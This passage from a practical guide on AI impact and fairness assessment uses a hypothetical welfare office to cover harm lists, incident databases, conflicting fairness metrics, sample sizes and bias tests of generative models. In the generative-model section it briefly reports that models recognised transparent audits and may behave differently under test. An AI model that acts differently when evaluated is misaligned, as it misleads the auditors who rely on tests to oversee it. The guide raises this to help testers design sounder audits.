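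*Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a standard from the government agency Accessibility Standards Canada, centres on this problem. It uses the term "statistical discrimination" for the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average. It distinguishes this from biased data, because representing disabled people in proportion to their numbers would not fix it. In the example above, a proportional set of recordings would contain 0.1% synthesised speech, and a developer could ignore all of it and still report 99.9% accuracy. Collecting extra recordings might help these callers, but the next caller may have a voice or device that nobody recorded.

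The standard therefore relies heavily on choice and direct testing. Its main requirements for a reviewer are these:

- Relevant disabled people or their organisations test a system's accessibility before use, and the organisation pays them fairly. When it is buying a system, they also take part in the impact assessment.
- The organisation reports performance separately for disabled people.
- Assessors give priority to risks to disabled people and do not base the assessment only on effects on the majority.
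- If serious or irreversible harm is possible, the lack of a precise figure is no reason to delay prevention.
- People can ask for a decision made without AI, or one that a human directly oversees and verifies. This route must match the AI route in availability, cost and convenience, and be reasonably quick.
- Neutral experts confirm that a product meets the accessibility and equity criteria before the organisation finally decides to buy it.

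An example in the annex shows why the alternative matters. A hypothetical dataset contains face images of 100,000 people, over 90% of them without disabilities, taken in controlled laboratory settings. Accessibility Standards Canada considers these data appropriate for a tool that helps flight attendants check passport photos, if a human can identify the traveller without delay or loss of service. It considers the same data inappropriate for a system that controls entry to a building with no human oversight and no alternative. The software might misread the same face in both cases, but only in the second would the person be stuck outside. Similarly, the welfare office's line might be acceptable only with a receptionist on hand.

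The standard also asks assessors to consider cumulative harm, meaning small harms that build up over time. Suppose a disabled applicant needs 15 extra minutes to book an interview, 40 to upload documents and 20 to correct a letter. Each delay would get a low rating in its own assessment, but together they add 75 minutes to every claim, and the same person may face similar delays from a bank and a hospital. The reviewers of one system cannot measure all of this, but they can at least add up the extra time across the office's own services.

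The standard is voluntary and sets no threshold for error rates. Accessibility Standards Canada argues that precise technical requirements could not keep up with AI or cover the variety of disabled people's needs, and it plans to issue more exact guidance later. That is reasonable, but reviewers must decide for themselves how much slower a human route can be before it stops being equivalent. A committee agreed the requirements by consensus, and the agency's rules require at least 30% of the committee's experts to be people with disabilities and lived experience. This makes the standard a good source of entries for the list, but does not show that organisations following it cause less harm.

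### Using past incidents

Reviewers can also learn from public databases of news reports about AI systems that have already hurt someone. Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in *AI for All*, searched two of these databases for cases involving diversity and inclusion. They analysed all 551 incidents they had collected from the AI Incident Database in July 2023, and the first 310 of 575 from a similar database, AIAAIC.

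They sorted the incidents with a decision tree of four questions:

1. Did the incident affect any person, directly or indirectly? If not, it is unrelated to diversity and inclusion.
2. Does the report explicitly mention an attribute such as race, disability, language or income? If so, it is related.
3. If no attribute appears, does the incident involve bias, unfairness or discrimination? If so, the researchers need more information.
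4. If not, is there an indirect clue, such as the names of the people harmed? If so, they again need more information. Otherwise, the incident is unrelated.

An AI system that judged a beauty contest picked mostly white winners. Researchers found it racially biased, so the incident counts as related. When the International Baccalaureate replaced its exams with calculated scores during the pandemic, teachers and students complained of unfairness. The report named no affected group, so the case needs more information.

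| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents analysed | 551 | 310 |
| Related to diversity and inclusion | 189 (34%) | 144 (46%) |
| More information needed | 80 (15%) | 50 (16%) |
| Involving race | 78 | 62 |
| Involving gender | 60 | 36 |
| Involving age | 24 | 40 |

An incident can involve several attributes. According to the paper's abstract, almost half of the incidents are related, but this is true only of the second database. The sorting also took a lot of judgement. When a second researcher independently sorted the first 100 incidents, the two disagreed on 26 and settled them by discussion. Seven practitioners later sorted ten incidents each. All seven matched the researchers' answers on three incidents; they came close on five and were divided on the other two.

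Shams and colleagues advise developers to pay particular attention to race, gender and age. Reviewers should have entries for all three, but the incident counts are a poor guide to which harms are most common, because they depend on what journalists noticed and what the databases accepted. Journalists rarely report on someone who gives up on a phone line, for example. Age appears in 13% of the related incidents in one database and 28% in the other. The Reddit users' accounts in *Move Fast and Mend Things* are also incomplete, and probably underrepresent older adults, women and people who don't speak English.

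The "unrelated" label also needs care. The researchers applied it to a report on surgical robots that counted 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths, because they found no attribute or sign of bias in the summary. That summary doesn't show whether some groups were injured more than others. Reviewers should therefore use incidents to add harms to their list, and never remove a harm because they found no similar incident.

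An office can also use the decision tree on its own complaints. A note that reads "caller angry, line hung up on him twice" doesn't mention a disability, but it suggests unfair treatment, so someone should call him back and find out why.

The welfare office should look for failures in speech recognition, in welfare services, and of the same kind in unrelated fields, because searching only for incidents with the same product would miss useful cases. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool for this kind of search that covers 2,034 incidents. The tool matches a new product with past incidents by technology, field, scale, users and other features, as well as by the wording of the descriptions. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, it recommended an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations, whereas a search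 based on wording alone suggested a dispute about an image generator's training data.

GPT-4o rated the tool's suggestion above the simpler search's in 86% of 246 comparisons. But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the tool, so the result partly reflects GPT-4o's consistency with its own scores. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86%. The 21 people who tried the tool rated their risk plans higher afterwards, but there was no comparison group, and spending more than an hour thinking about risks might have had the same effect. The original version did not match incidents by vulnerable groups or existing safeguards, but Tang and colleagues added both after talking to the users.

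### Asking a language model for harms

A language model can suggest harms directly, which may help most with staff who see no point in the exercise. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, sat in on meetings at a technology organisation and asked a data scientist about ethical risks in a project. The data scientist immediately said there were none.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in the subject. Each listed possible harms from their own project without help, then did the same for a different fairness goal after reading two short stories written by GPT-4o. Some participants got stories from a single simple prompt, while others got them from a longer process that looked for overlooked people, rejected obvious plots, added concrete details and kept the most severe results. In one story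 from the longer process, a maintenance system delays repairs to a lift because only one employee, who is disabled, uses it.

With the simple stories, participants spent an average of 8.3 minutes on the task and added 0.31 new categories of harm. With the reworked stories, they spent 16.6 minutes and added 1.38. People tended to skim the simple stories, and one asked whether he could copy and paste a scenario into the form. But in a separate test, fewer of the reworked stories were relevant to the system (89%, compared with 98% of the simple ones) because some were too dramatic. Nahar and colleagues counted categories without checking whether the harms were likely to happen. Their method is a good way to get a reluctant team thinking, but it cannot produce a complete list because it deliberately focuses on a few shocking cases.

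Teams already willing to do the work seem to gain less from an AI assistant. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people and provided an assistant based on GPT-4.1 in half of the workshops. For a chatbot companion, teams with AI listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80. Raters with legal or AI engineering jobs found the risks from the teams with AI slightly more plausible (3.86 out of 5 against 3.56) and slightly more severe. For a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant, teams with AI listed 46 risks and teams without it listed 42, and both ratings hardly differed. With so few teams, one talkative group could account for much of the difference in the number of risks.

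The omissions matter more for this kind of list. Govers and colleagues noticed that the AI mostly listed risks about what the model could or couldn't do, while people thought of more systemic and long-term risks. At the welfare office, an assistant like this might suggest that the line mishears accents but miss what happens when the reception desk closes. One participant also said that teams short of time became "less critical of what the tool said".

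Both experiments used models that are now well behind the best available. A current model would probably write less generic stories and know more about kidney allocation, but a tired team could still accept its suggestions without thinking.

The reviewers should write their own list first, as most of the workshop participants preferred to do. They can then ask the model narrow questions, such as "Who might never receive this text message, and why?" People should rate the severity of each harm, because GPT-4o tended to overrate the severity of the simple stories in tests by Nahar and colleagues. The reviewers should also mark which entries came from the model and ask a caseworker or claimant whether each one could happen. For example, the model might suggest that a text message could go to a phone that an applicant's former partner still controls. If a caseworker remembers two such cases,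 the reviewers add the entry to the table.

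## Testing for unequal results before launch

Testing for some of the harms on a list, such as "the model sends more honest migrants for checking", requires counting results across many people. To test its scoring model, the welfare office would choose an outcome and the groups to compare, obtain data, decide which measures to use and how large a gap to accept, run the model, and report the results with their uncertainty. It should settle the measures and the acceptable gap before anyone sees a result, because afterwards a team can usually find some measure on which its model looks fair.

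### The outcome, the groups and the data

The outcome is what the model should predict, defined so that a person could verify it. "Error or fraud" is too broad, because it covers both an invented child and a missing payslip. If any mistake on the form counts, people who struggle with forms will meet this definition more often, even when they are entitled to the full amount they claimed. A better definition is "The office would have overpaid this applicant by more than £50 a month".

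The groups to compare come from the list of harms. The office should name a few main comparisons, such as migrants versus locally born applicants, and label the rest as exploratory.

For each person in the test, the reviewers need the model's output, the true outcome and the person's group. They should use cases outside the model's training data, since a model usually does better on cases it has learned from. The sample should be random and include applications that nobody investigated at the time.

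### Four counts and four measures

Every person in the test falls into one of four categories. A true positive is someone the model flags who needs checking, and a false positive is someone it flags who doesn't. A false negative is someone the model fails to flag who needs checking, and a true negative is someone it correctly doesn't flag.

In a hypothetical test, groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each. The base rate, the share of applicants who need checking, is 10% in group A and 20% in B. In both groups, the model correctly flags 80% of those who need checking and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

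| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Need checking | 100 | 200 |
| True positives (TP) | 80 | 160 |
| False negatives (FN) | 20 | 40 |
| False positives (FP) | 90 | 80 |
| True negatives (TN) | 810 | 720 |
| Flagged in total | 170 | 240 |

Reviewers can calculate several fairness measures from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone in the group | 17% | 24% |
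| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | FP ÷ (FP + TP) | 53% | 33% |
| False positive share | FP ÷ everyone in the group | 9% | 8% |

Statistical parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. This model fails that test, with the worse result for group B. The false discovery rate is worse for group A, where more than half of the people flagged are innocent. The false positive share is also slightly worse for group A, while the false positive rate is the same for both groups. It could therefore be truthful both for the vendor to advertise equal error rates and for a campaigner to say that the model flags group B 41% more often.

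### Why the measures conflict

The model makes the same proportion of mistakes about honest people in both groups. But group B has fewer honest people to flag by mistake and more people to flag correctly, so a smaller part of its flagged pile consists of mistakes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed this as an equation. In the terms used here, with *p* for the base rate, it is:

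False positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate)] × share caught

This gives 0.111 × 1.125 × 0.8 for group A and 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 for group B, both of which come to 10%. If the two groups differ in *p*, the other three quantities cannot all be the same for both, as long as the model correctly flags some people and wrongly flags others.

The office could equalise the false discovery rate at 33% and still catch 80% of the people who need checking in each group, but it would have to cut the false positives in group A from 90 to 40. The false positive rate in group A would then fall to 4.4%, and honest people in group B would be more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group A. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that when base rates differ, groups can have the same share caught and the same false discovery rate only if their false positive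 rates differ.

Statistical parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of each group, also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. If a model has the same false positive rate in both groups and catches the same share of the people who need checking, it will flag a larger share of the group with the higher base rate. The only exception is a model that flags honest people as often as people who need checking, which would be useless.

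Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that in each group, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% need checking. The second is that people who need checking have the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who don't need checking have the same average score in each group. All three can be met only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and meeting them approximately requires data that come close to one of those two cases. The proof also applies to human judgement, so the office would not avoid the problem by giving the scoring back to caseworkers.

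Both proofs grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that each side was right about its own measure. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool that satisfied Northpointe's measure had to fail ProPublica's.

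The proofs show that some inequality must remain, but they do not justify every gap, because the office chooses which measure to equalise and the recorded base rates may be wrong. In the COMPAS data, for instance, reoffending means being arrested again, which depends partly on where the police patrol. A vendor that responds to a large gap by saying "perfect fairness is impossible" should be able to say which measure it equalised instead, and why that one matters more to the people affected.

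### Choosing a measure and a limit

The measure used to compare groups should match the harm that an error could cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends comparing false negative rates when a screening test leads only to a second look, and false positive rates when the decision is whether to detain someone, because a false positive then means locking up a person who would not have offended. A doctor who reads a risk score needs it to be calibrated.

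The book also works through a case in which two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. At a single cut-off, about 73% of flagged people in one group and 69% in the other truly have the property, but the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. A reviewer who checked only the first pair of figures would miss the larger difference.

A check by the welfare office can stop someone's income for four weeks, so the office should use the false positive rate as its main measure. It should also compare the share of real cases the model catches, since a model could have a low false positive rate because it flags hardly anyone. If the office used the same model to offer debt advice, people would be harmed by being missed, so the false negative rate would matter most.

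To set a limit on the gap, the office can calculate how many people it affects. If 3,000 honest migrants apply each year, a gap of five percentage points means that 150 more of them wait for their money than would at the other group's rate. The head of the office will find that number more useful than 0.05 when discussing what is acceptable. The reviewers should then record the measure, the groups, the limit, the model version and the date.

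### The four-fifths rule

Many organisations use a threshold from American employment law. Under federal guidelines published in 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If an employer hires 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.70, which is below the threshold of 0.80.

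The same decisions can pass or fail depending on which outcome the reviewers count. In the invented test, the model flags 17% of group A and 24% of group B. The ratio is 17/24, or 0.71, which fails. But the shares not flagged are 83% and 76%, and their ratio is 76/83, or 0.92, which passes easily.

The rule was written for jobs, where selection is a benefit, so not being flagged is the closer equivalent to being selected. Taken literally, the failing version would treat group A as the disadvantaged group because the model flags it less often. But comparing the shares of people not flagged makes the rule very lenient when flags are rare. A model that flagged 1% of one group and 3% of another would score 0.98, although the second group was three times as likely to face an investigation.

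The rule was not meant to be applied mechanically either. Under the guidelines, as reproduced in EEOC (2024), a smaller difference can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one can be discounted if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

The rule's legal future is uncertain. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional, arguing that they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the rescission would not change how other agencies use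 the guidelines. The experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers to keep analysing their results for adverse impact anyway. That seems right, but the ratio works best as a quick warning, and a limit stated as a number of people is a better basis for a decision.

### How many people a test needs

A small test can easily miss a serious gap. The usual approach is to accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance) and to require an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (80% power). With error rates *a* and *b*, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

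7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

| Error rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 10% and 15% | About 680 |
| 10% and 12.5% | About 2,500 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times the sample. These sample sizes also count only people in the measure's denominator. Testing the false positive rate requires 680 honest applicants, so the office would need about 850 people from group B, where 80% are honest. Testing the false discovery rate requires 680 flagged people, which would take 4,000 applicants from group A, where the model flags 17%.

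Once it has the sample, the office settles on the model version and cut-off it plans to use, then runs the test. It should report each rate with the number of people it is based on and a 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how precise the estimate is. In the invented test, the gap in false positive rates is zero, with an interval of about three percentage points either way. If the office had set a limit of five points, the model would pass because the whole interval is within it.

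With only a quarter as many people, the interval would widen to nearly six points either way. The measured gap would still be zero, but the correct verdict would be "inconclusive". Many test reports wrongly treat "we found no significant difference" as "there is no difference". An office that tests 30 people per group will almost never find a significant difference of five points, even if the model produces one.

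### Small and intersectional groups

Combining characteristics quickly produces small groups. Dividing applicants by two sexes, three age bands, four regions of birth, and whether they are disabled gives 48 groups. A test with 2,000 honest applicants would have about 42 in each group on average, and far fewer in some. If the model wrongly flagged 6 people in a group of 40, the measured false positive rate would be 15%, but the confidence interval would run from about 7% to 29%, so the true rate could be better than average or much worse.

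At 5% significance, 48 comparisons would also produce two or three false alarms on average, even if the model treated everyone alike. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison, but that makes real problems in small groups even harder to find. It is better to name three or four intersectional groups in advance, based on what claimants and caseworkers have said, and to treat a surprising result elsewhere as a reason to collect more data.

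The office can test every past applicant from a small group instead of a random sample. It can also run the current model on several years of old applications. For hiring tests with few applicants, the EEOC guidelines similarly suggest using evidence from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. Merging groups makes sense only if the same fault would plausibly affect all of them, which is rarely true of a category as broad as "disabled". MAMMOth, an EU-funded project that ended in October 2025, offers FairBench, a software library for comparing results across several characteristics at once. FairBench reduces the calculation work, but it can't make up for having too few people in a group.

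For very small groups, someone should read each wrong decision and look for a cause, such as the model treating foreign pension income as undeclared.

### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

All of these measures require the reviewers to know who really needed checking. In practice, reviewers often rely on what earlier inspectors found, which depends partly on how thorough those inspectors were.

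This can make a test show a gap that does not exist. Suppose 150 of 1,000 people in each of two groups truly need checking. In each group, the model flags 120 of those 150 and wrongly flags 85 of the other 850, a false positive rate of 10%. But past inspectors found 90% of the true cases in one group and only 60% in the other. Reviewers who trust the records will count everyone the inspectors missed as honest. If the misses were random, the false positive rate will appear to be 11% in the closely inspected group and 15% in the other. The model will look biased against the group that inspectors treated more leniently, and a team that adjusted the model to remove this apparent bias would make things worse for the group that inspectors had already targeted.

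The best remedy is to have experienced caseworkers relabel a random sample of old applications without seeing the model's score, the earlier verdict or, where possible, the applicant's group. Two of them should independently check some of the same files. If they disagree on 15% of those files, a five-point gap between groups may come from the labelling. At an hour a file, 1,400 applications would take one person most of a year. But without new labels, the office is testing whether the model agrees with its former inspectors. CSIRO also recommends that subject experts oversee validation and look for mislabelled data and proxy variables.

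### When nobody recorded the groups

If an office has no record of its applicants' ethnicity or disabilities, it cannot directly compare error rates by ethnicity or disability. Sometimes the office avoided collecting this information to protect people.

Article 4a of the EU AI Act permits organisations to use such sensitive data to look for bias, under the conditions described earlier. The office must also use pseudonyms, limit reuse, document who had access, and record why no other data would do. The permission also covers systems that are not high-risk, if the bias could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Union explains this extension with the example of scoring tools for public permits and licences, which can exclude groups from public services.

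EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of European digital rights groups, lists the processing of sensitive data among the areas where the Omnibus weakens or complicates safeguards. A file of claimants' ethnic origins would be dangerous if the office kept it or let investigators see it. The risk is much smaller if the office limits the sample to 2,000 people, has a separate team handle the data and sets a date for deleting it.

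In the United States, the main obstacle to this testing may soon be that fewer organisations keep demographic data. EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers and others give the demographic make-up of their workforces. Employers could still collect this data to test hiring software, but they would have one less reason to do so.

The most reliable way to find out which groups people in the test sample belong to is usually a voluntary survey that clearly explains its purpose. The people who answer may differ from those who don't, so the reviewers should compare the model's scores for both. Some organisations instead guess ethnicity from names or postcodes. Wrong guesses tend to make differences between groups look smaller. If the model's error rates are 10% and 20% for two equally large groups, and the guesses are right 80% of the time for both, the measured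 rates will be 12% and 18%. Organisations also shouldn't use these guesses to make decisions about individuals.

### Testing a supplier's model

A supplier may hold the model while the office holds the data, and both may be unwilling to share. In the EU, Article 4a makes this problem harder to solve because it bars other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data used for a bias test.

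The office can work within this rule by giving each test application a random number, removing the sensitive characteristics and sending the rest through the supplier's ordinary interface. The supplier returns a score for each number, and the office matches the scores to the characteristics on its own computers, so the supplier never sees the characteristics. The office needs to check that the applications don't reveal the same information, as a medical letter in a disability claim could. If they do, it can ask to run the model on its own machines. It should also get legal advice on whether a contractor who does the analysis counts as another party.

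A supplier that refuses may offer its own test results instead. The office should ask for the four basic counts in each group, from which it can calculate every measure above. It can't tell what the supplier measured from a statement that the model "passed fairness testing" or "meets the four-fifths rule". The office also needs to know which version the supplier tested, when and at what cut-off, where the people in the test came from, and how the supplier decided who was a true positive. CSIRO advises the organisation deploying a system to test for bias in its own setting. A contract can give the office the right to do this before paying and again after each new version.

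### When live applicants differ from the test

A model's flags can become less reliable when the population changes, even if the model and its error rates stay the same. Suppose the base rate in group A falls from 10% to 5% because the office has simplified its form. The model still catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so per 1,000 people it flags 40 correctly and 95 wrongly. The false discovery rate rises from 53% to 70%.

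The error rates may also change, such as when a factory closure brings in applicants with work histories that are rare in the old files. CSIRO also warns about testing under ideal conditions that don't resemble real use, such as with complete, neatly typed applications when half of the real ones are missing a page. Amsterdam's welfare model, for example, showed a different pattern of bias in its pilot than in earlier tests.

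Before any pilot, the office can run a silent test, in which the model scores current applications for a few weeks but no caseworker sees the scores. This tests the model on the real population without exposing anyone to a wrong decision. Caseworkers still have to examine a random sample of the applications to establish the true outcomes.

A silent test doesn't show how caseworkers react to the scores. If they overrule the model for locally born applicants but follow it for migrants, the checks will be unfair even if the scores are fair. The office can test for this by giving caseworkers old applications with randomly assigned high or low scores and comparing how they respond to each group. None of these tests covers people who never managed to apply, so the office still needs the trials of the forms and phone lines.

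### Testing generative models

The measures above still apply if the office uses a generative model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an application needs checking. They are less useful if the model summarises an application or drafts a letter, because those tasks have no single right answer. Reviewers can instead change one detail in the application, such as a name or pronoun, and compare what the model writes for each version.

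Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did this with real notes on older people from a London local authority. He made male and female versions of 617 records and discarded pairs that differed in anything except gender. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women on any measure. Google's Gemma did:

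| Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms about physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms about mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

In Rickman's test, a model's summary for one man listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while its summary of otherwise identical notes about a woman mentioned only "health complications". The model rarely invented illnesses but mostly left out women's, which could matter if a manager uses the summary to decide who gets care first. Rickman did not test whether managers' decisions changed, and the notes were all under about 500 words. The models tested date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current models, but the method is still good.

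Rickman also tested his measuring tools. He considered three programs for rating the tone of a text and dropped one because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the same note, before any model had summarised the note. An office that uses one AI model to judge another should test the judging model in the same way.

For yes-or-no answers, researchers often report a flip rate, the share of answers that change when an irrelevant detail changes. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models that grade call-centre workers, using 3,000 real call transcripts. When the researchers changed details such as the worker's name, politeness or past scores, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the judgements flipped. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly. The researchers worked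 with Observe.AI, a company in this field, which gave them realistic data but also a commercial interest in the subject.

A flip rate needs a baseline, because generative models may change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. *Instability Floors* (2026) calls the rate at which this happens the instability floor. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites floors of 2.5% to 23.7% across six models given clinical tasks. If a model changes 8% of its answers when a name in the prompt changes, and its instability floor is also 8%, the flip rate is not evidence of bias.

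Flip rates can also hide bias. *Instability Floors* shows that, for a yes-or-no action, the expected flip rate is the floor plus the square of the detail's effect on the probability. Suppose a model recommends a check 20% of the time for one name and 30% of the time for another. The floor is 37% and the flip rate is 38%. Most reviewers would dismiss that difference, even though the model recommends checks 50% more often for the second name. Reviewers should therefore report the flips and also run each version many times to compare how often the model recommends a check.

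The format of a test can affect decisions more than the demographic detail does. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), repeating a large test with a different random shuffle changed 0.52% of decisions, but swapping the order of the answer options changed 38% to 73% on some models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. They treat this result as conclusive for ratings in all three fields, but for rankings only in hiring. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured.

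The models also recognised transparent audits nearly every time, so a result that shows no bias may partly reflect how they behave during tests. Reviewers should use complete, realistic applications and vary the order of options. *Position* (2026) recommends fixing the random seed, the number that controls a model's random choices, so that both versions of a prompt run under the same conditions. This helps isolate the effect of a name, but the office should also test with the settings its staff will use.

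To test a tool that summarises applications, the welfare office could take 200 real applications, make two versions of each that differ only in the applicant's name, and run each version through the tool five times, producing 2,000 summaries. Reviewers would count how often the summaries leave out rent arrears or a disability, and compare the difference between names with the variation among repeated runs. Caseworkers who don't know about the two versions could then rate how urgent each case looks.

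Even if the test found no difference, it would cover only the effect of the name. Real migrants' applications may also contain foreign documents, gaps in employment and less fluent English, and the model may summarise those badly whatever the name. The office should also take a sample of real, unaltered applications from each group, compare the summaries with the originals, and count what is missing.

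## Deciding whether to fix, limit or stop a system, and checking it after launch

By the end of testing, the welfare office may know that its model wrongly flags too many migrants, that blind applicants can't upload their documents, and that a claimants' group opposes the whole project. Somebody then has to decide whether to change the model, restrict it or drop it.

Deciding whether to fix, limit or stop a system is easier if the office considered doing without AI before it looked at any product. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) criticises state leaders who plan how to introduce a system before asking whether to use one. Once an office has paid a vendor and announced a launch date, stopping looks like waste, even if going ahead would cost more. The Federation's *A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in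 AI* (2026) reports that 85% of the fraud findings made by Michigan's automated unemployment benefits system were wrong.

Before using AI, the welfare office could try a shorter form, a reminder about missing payslips or random checks. But rejecting AI leaves people with the existing process, which may be worse, so the office should test that process too.

### The options after a finding

| Option | When it fits | Cost or side effect | Evidence needed before approval |
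|---|---|---|---|
| Change the data or model | Reviewers know the cause, such as a proxy or bad labels | Weeks of work; errors may move to another group | A full retest on cases the developers did not use for the fix |
| Change the cut-off for everyone | Many wrong flags have borderline scores | Fewer wrong flags but more missed cases, or the reverse | Both kinds of error for each group, at several cut-offs |
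| Narrow the use | The model fails on one type of case | Excluded people may wait longer | A trial in which staff reliably spot the excluded cases |
| Add a human route | Some people can't use the system, or a person can easily spot its mistakes | Staff time; staff may defer to the score | A trial in which the route is as quick and staff overturn wrong results |
| Delay | Results are inconclusive, or the vendor withholds data | Any harm from the old process continues | A specific question, with an owner and a deadline |
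| Abandon | No fix brings the harm within the limit, or a simpler method works as well | Money already spent, and perhaps exit fees | A test of whatever will replace the system |

Changing the cut-off is quick, but it can be unpopular with the people who use the system, as happened with British police. They use facial recognition to compare pictures of suspects with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the chiefs' national council raised the cut-off for a match, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer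 leads, and the council reversed the change a month later.

Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), so a fall of that size would mean 10,500 fewer searches with a lead. But some of the lost leads would have pointed to innocent people. To weigh the change properly, the council needed to know how many correct matches it would lose and what the error rates were for each group. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that the false positive rate in later published tests was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

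The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm and relies on trained staff to check every match in the meantime. Such checks can fail, as in a case Wilding and Booth describe in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Face-matching software confused a man with another person of south Asian heritage, and police arrested him for a burglary in a city he had never visited.

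### When a remaining gap is justified

Few fixes remove a gap completely. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) explains that in EU law, a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage can still be lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is proportionate. In American employment law, the person suing must prove the unequal effect, and the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The person suing must also prove any claim that the employer refused a less harmful alternative that would work as well.

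A reviewer can use the same reasoning outside court. The system's aim should be specific enough to measure, such as finding overpayments of more than £50 a month, because someone could excuse almost any gap by citing "efficiency". The reviewer then compares the system's harm with the harm from alternatives, including the existing human process.

Suppose 2,000 of the office's 20,000 applications a year contain such an overpayment. The other 18,000 come from honest people, 3,000 of them migrants. The office can check 2,000 applications and has tested four ways of choosing them:

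| Method | Honest migrants checked | Other honest applicants checked | Overpayments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers choose | 270 (9.0%) | 1,140 (7.6%) | 590 |
| Model, first version | 360 (12.0%) | 900 (6.0%) | 740 |
| Model without past addresses | 255 (8.5%) | 1,020 (6.8%) | 725 |
| Random choice | 300 (10.0%) | 1,500 (10.0%) | 200 |

The first version of the model is hard to justify. Without the number of past addresses as an input, the model selects 105 fewer honest migrants for checks and misses only 15 more overpayments, although it selects 120 more of the other honest applicants. Random selection leaves no gap between the two groups, but it results in the largest number of checks on honest people and finds the fewest overpayments.

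The revised model still has a gap of 1.7 percentage points, or about 51 migrants a year, slightly wider than the caseworkers' gap of 1.4 points. But honest people in both groups face fewer checks than they do now. That is a reasonable case for accepting the gap, provided the office has looked for something better. If a fairer model is available, the caseworkers' bias is a poor reason to use this one.

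The office can also make wrong checks less harmful by continuing to pay people while it checks them. Honest applicants are owed the money anyway, so the extra cost comes from the 725 who are not entitled to all of it. If the average overpayment during a four-week check is £550, the cost is about £400,000 a year, some of which the office could reclaim.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department opinion on the EEOC's guidelines mentioned earlier, argues for a much easier test for employers. An employer would only need to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and an alternative would have to work equally well, with cost taken into account. If the figures above came from a hiring test, the 15 lost successes might be enough to defend the first version. But the opinion is the executive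 branch's view, and a court may disagree.

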